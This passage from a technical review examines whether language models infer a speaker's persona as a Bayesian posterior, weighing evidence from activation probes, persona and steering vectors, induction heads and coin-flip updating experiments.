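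He then trained a small transformer on the text. A probe recovered the posterior with an R² of 0.49, and its top choice was the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact calculation. A network trained on text with switches to any direction, not just neighbours, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore came from the network recognising the current direction, and little came from it knowing how directions follow one another. An R² of 0.49 is also low enough that the network could be updating by the wrong amount, though the exact calculation had the advantage of using the steered model's own probabilities.

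### Reading a user's attributes

Probes can also detect attributes of a model's user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on thousands of synthetic conversations with Llama 2 13B. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes' published accuracies with those of classifiers that used only the wording of the conversations.

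| Attribute | Probe on activations | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The comparison shows that the probe could be inferring these attributes itself, using activations that merely record which words appeared. It doesn't show that Llama lacks a model of its user, because a Bayesian reader would also have to infer the attributes from wording.

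One solution is to keep the words fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* had a model read the same reply under two system prompts that described different speakers, then compared the activations, so wording can't explain the difference. But this shows only that the model encodes what it was told about the speaker, which is easier than inferring the speaker from clues.

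Probes also give weaker results on real conversations than on synthetic ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probes on Gemma and Llama generally beat a baseline of always guessing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers. For education, the Gemma probes failed to beat the baseline on one of the two datasets.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) tested whether a model uses such a reading. Llama 3.3 70B played both sides of 28 conversations about planning research. The speakers ranged from a school student to a professor, and they never stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80, where chance was 25%, but accuracy fell almost to chance by layer 40.

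The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, added the difference in activations at various layers, and measured how much of it reached a probe at the last layer. On a scale where 1 means complete transfer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where expertise was easiest to read, and 0.86 at layer 36.

The late effect is less surprising than it looks, because adding the whole difference between two sets of activations turns one set into the other, and a late replacement leaves few layers in which the original conversation could influence the reply again. The early result is more informative because it suggests that later layers extract the evidence from the conversation again. A reading at layer 8 would then be a by-product or an early step rather than the quantity that controls the reply.

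### Why a direction is not yet a posterior

In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues published persona vectors, a widely used method for monitoring and changing a model's traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain description of a trait and produces a steering vector like those of Bigelow and colleagues.

Persona vectors can therefore meet the requirements of readability and control, but this would be true under many accounts of how the model works. Suppose the activations $h$ with and without a trait form two normal distributions with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. Then

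$$\log \frac{P(\text{trait} \mid h)}{P(\text{no trait} \mid h)} = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant}$$

The left-hand side is the experimenter's posterior log odds for the trait, given the activations. It rises linearly with the activations, but it need not be the network's posterior about the speaker, given the text.

The next table shows four quantities that a network might store along one direction while reading messages from the possible physician.

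| Latest message | Bayesian log odds | Number of terms so far | Share of messages with the term | Term in latest message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 0.41 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Term | 2.20 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| No term | 1.39 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| No term | 0.58 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |

All four quantities are higher on average for physicians than for laypeople, so a probe could use any of them to tell the two apart. Increasing any of them would also make the reply more clinical, if later layers use that quantity to choose words. The quantities differ in how they change. The units of a probe's reading are arbitrary, but in a Bayesian reader each term should raise the reading 2.2 times as much as the absence of a term lowers it.

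A direction in a model's activations can also predict behaviour without controlling it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found two directions in the same layer that fitted their traits equally well, but steering with the risk-calibration direction didn't work. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that directions for the five main personality traits were useful for detecting those traits, but the directions' effect on behaviour depended strongly on the context.

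The evidence on whether traits move together is mixed. The study of the 35-billion-parameter model looked for five separate traits and found mainly one axis, running from asking the user to acting alone. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that the vectors for extraversion and openness overlapped heavily. We would expect some overlap if a model infers characters. However, the textbook also describes work that combines ten personality vectors to set several traits at once. This would be possible if the model weights enough different characters, but not if it weights only one.

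The three requirements suggest a stricter test, which is to add a "physician" vector and check whether the probability of night work changes along with the probability of clinical terms. If clinical terms became more likely but the probability of night work stayed at 0.14, the vector would be controlling vocabulary rather than a belief about who is writing.

The assumption that beliefs lie along straight lines may also be too simple. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that models' beliefs about the average and spread of a set of numbers lie on smooth, curved surfaces. Moving activations in a straight line could take them off the surface, into states that don't correspond to any belief the model would normally hold.

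### How readings move during a conversation

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) comes close to tracking a persona's posterior as evidence arrives. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a growing list of first-person statements, such as one about not caring what others think, and measured how closely the activations matched each of three personas. They took every reading at the same final words, so differences in the last line can't explain the changes.

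As statements typical of psychopathy accumulated, the reading for that persona rose from 0.33 through 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.73 to 0.95, while the reading for agreeableness fell from 0.33 to 0.07. Both moved in the right direction, but the final readings add up to 1.02, so they can't both be exact probabilities of mutually exclusive personas. More importantly, nobody knows the model's prior or the correct posterior, and the paper acknowledges that it can't check the readings against a known posterior.

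The meaning of a direction may change over a long conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent a statement as factual at the beginning of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. This happened with information relevant to the conversation, while representations of general facts mostly stayed the same. The paper suggests that the model may be taking on a role the conversation calls for. That would fit persona inference, but the shift also means that a probe trained on short texts may give misleading readings late in a long conversation.

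Models' activations sometimes shift along a role direction even when the evidence about the role has changed little. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) had models play the user in 100 conversations and measured their activations along a direction representing the user's role. Their position declined over successive turns, whether or not the prompt described the user. Prompts that described the user's writing style even lowered the average position, from −1.69 to −1.80. A detailed description should make it clearer that the model is playing a user, although a user with a distinctive style may also differ from the average user that defines the direction. However, Lu and colleagues found that models in writing conversations sometimes moved back towards the assistant, so a steady decline isn't inevitable.

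### Circuits that copy

Researchers understand some copying mechanisms much better than any mechanism for inferring a speaker. The best known is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). Olsson and colleagues found that small transformers developed these heads at the same point in training as the ability to learn from context, and that removing the heads weakened that ability.

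Literal copying could repeat a physician's exact terms but not produce new ones. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words by meaning and helps with translation. When they disabled the heads that copy literally, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A network with both kinds of head could follow "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" and seem to represent a consistent speaker even if it doesn't.

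Copying by meaning still shouldn't make night work more likely when nobody has mentioned it. An experimenter could disable both kinds of attention head and test whether clinical terms still changed the prediction for night work. If they did, something other than these heads must be causing the change.

### The size of internal updates

No published experiment seems to have compared a persona reading from a language model's activations with a known posterior, message by message. The closest is Tsvilodub and colleagues' work on flight recommendations, where the hidden variable is the user's preferences. Changes in activations after a user's choice predicted a Bayesian program's change in belief with a correlation of 0.59 in the model trained to imitate that program and 0.53 in the model trained on correct answers. As with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, these correlations don't show whether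 the updates were the right size.

In a stronger test, Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted an average activation pattern for a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and checked whether the model's recommendation changed exactly when the Bayesian program's would. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77, where chance is about 0.5, and the other model scored 0.52. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. But the researchers had to alter eight layers and 33 tokens, because changing one layer at one token did nothing. They could still read the belief in the upper layers, but changing it there no longer changed the answer.

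A posterior also determines how much new evidence it takes to change a prediction. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this with coin flips in nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. A record of 64 flips should count for as much as 64 new ones, whether the model sees the full sequence or only the totals. But the sequence counted for 20 to 53 new flips and the totals for 9 to 151, and larger models were no closer to 64. When the models first reasoned in writing and stated the totals, both forms counted for 58 to 67 new flips.

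Li and colleagues also used a steering vector to change a model's prediction to the one it would have made after a different record of flips. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new flips undid the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. For a Bayesian reader, a real record of 64 flips would have kept about four fifths of its influence after the 16 new ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the models store a prediction without the evidence behind it, and reread the text to determine how much weight to give it. If personas work in the same way, a steering vector could make a model talk like a physician only until the next message from a layperson, whereas a change of prior should keep its full effect on the log odds.

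Jerpelea's method could provide the missing test for personas. An experimenter could steer one model to write as a physician or a layperson, calculate the exact posterior after every message, and train a second model on the text. They would set the probe's scale using only the first message of each document, then check whether later messages changed its reading by the correct amount in log odds. They would then reset the reading to its starting value and check whether the predictions for clinical terms and for night work both returned to their starting values.
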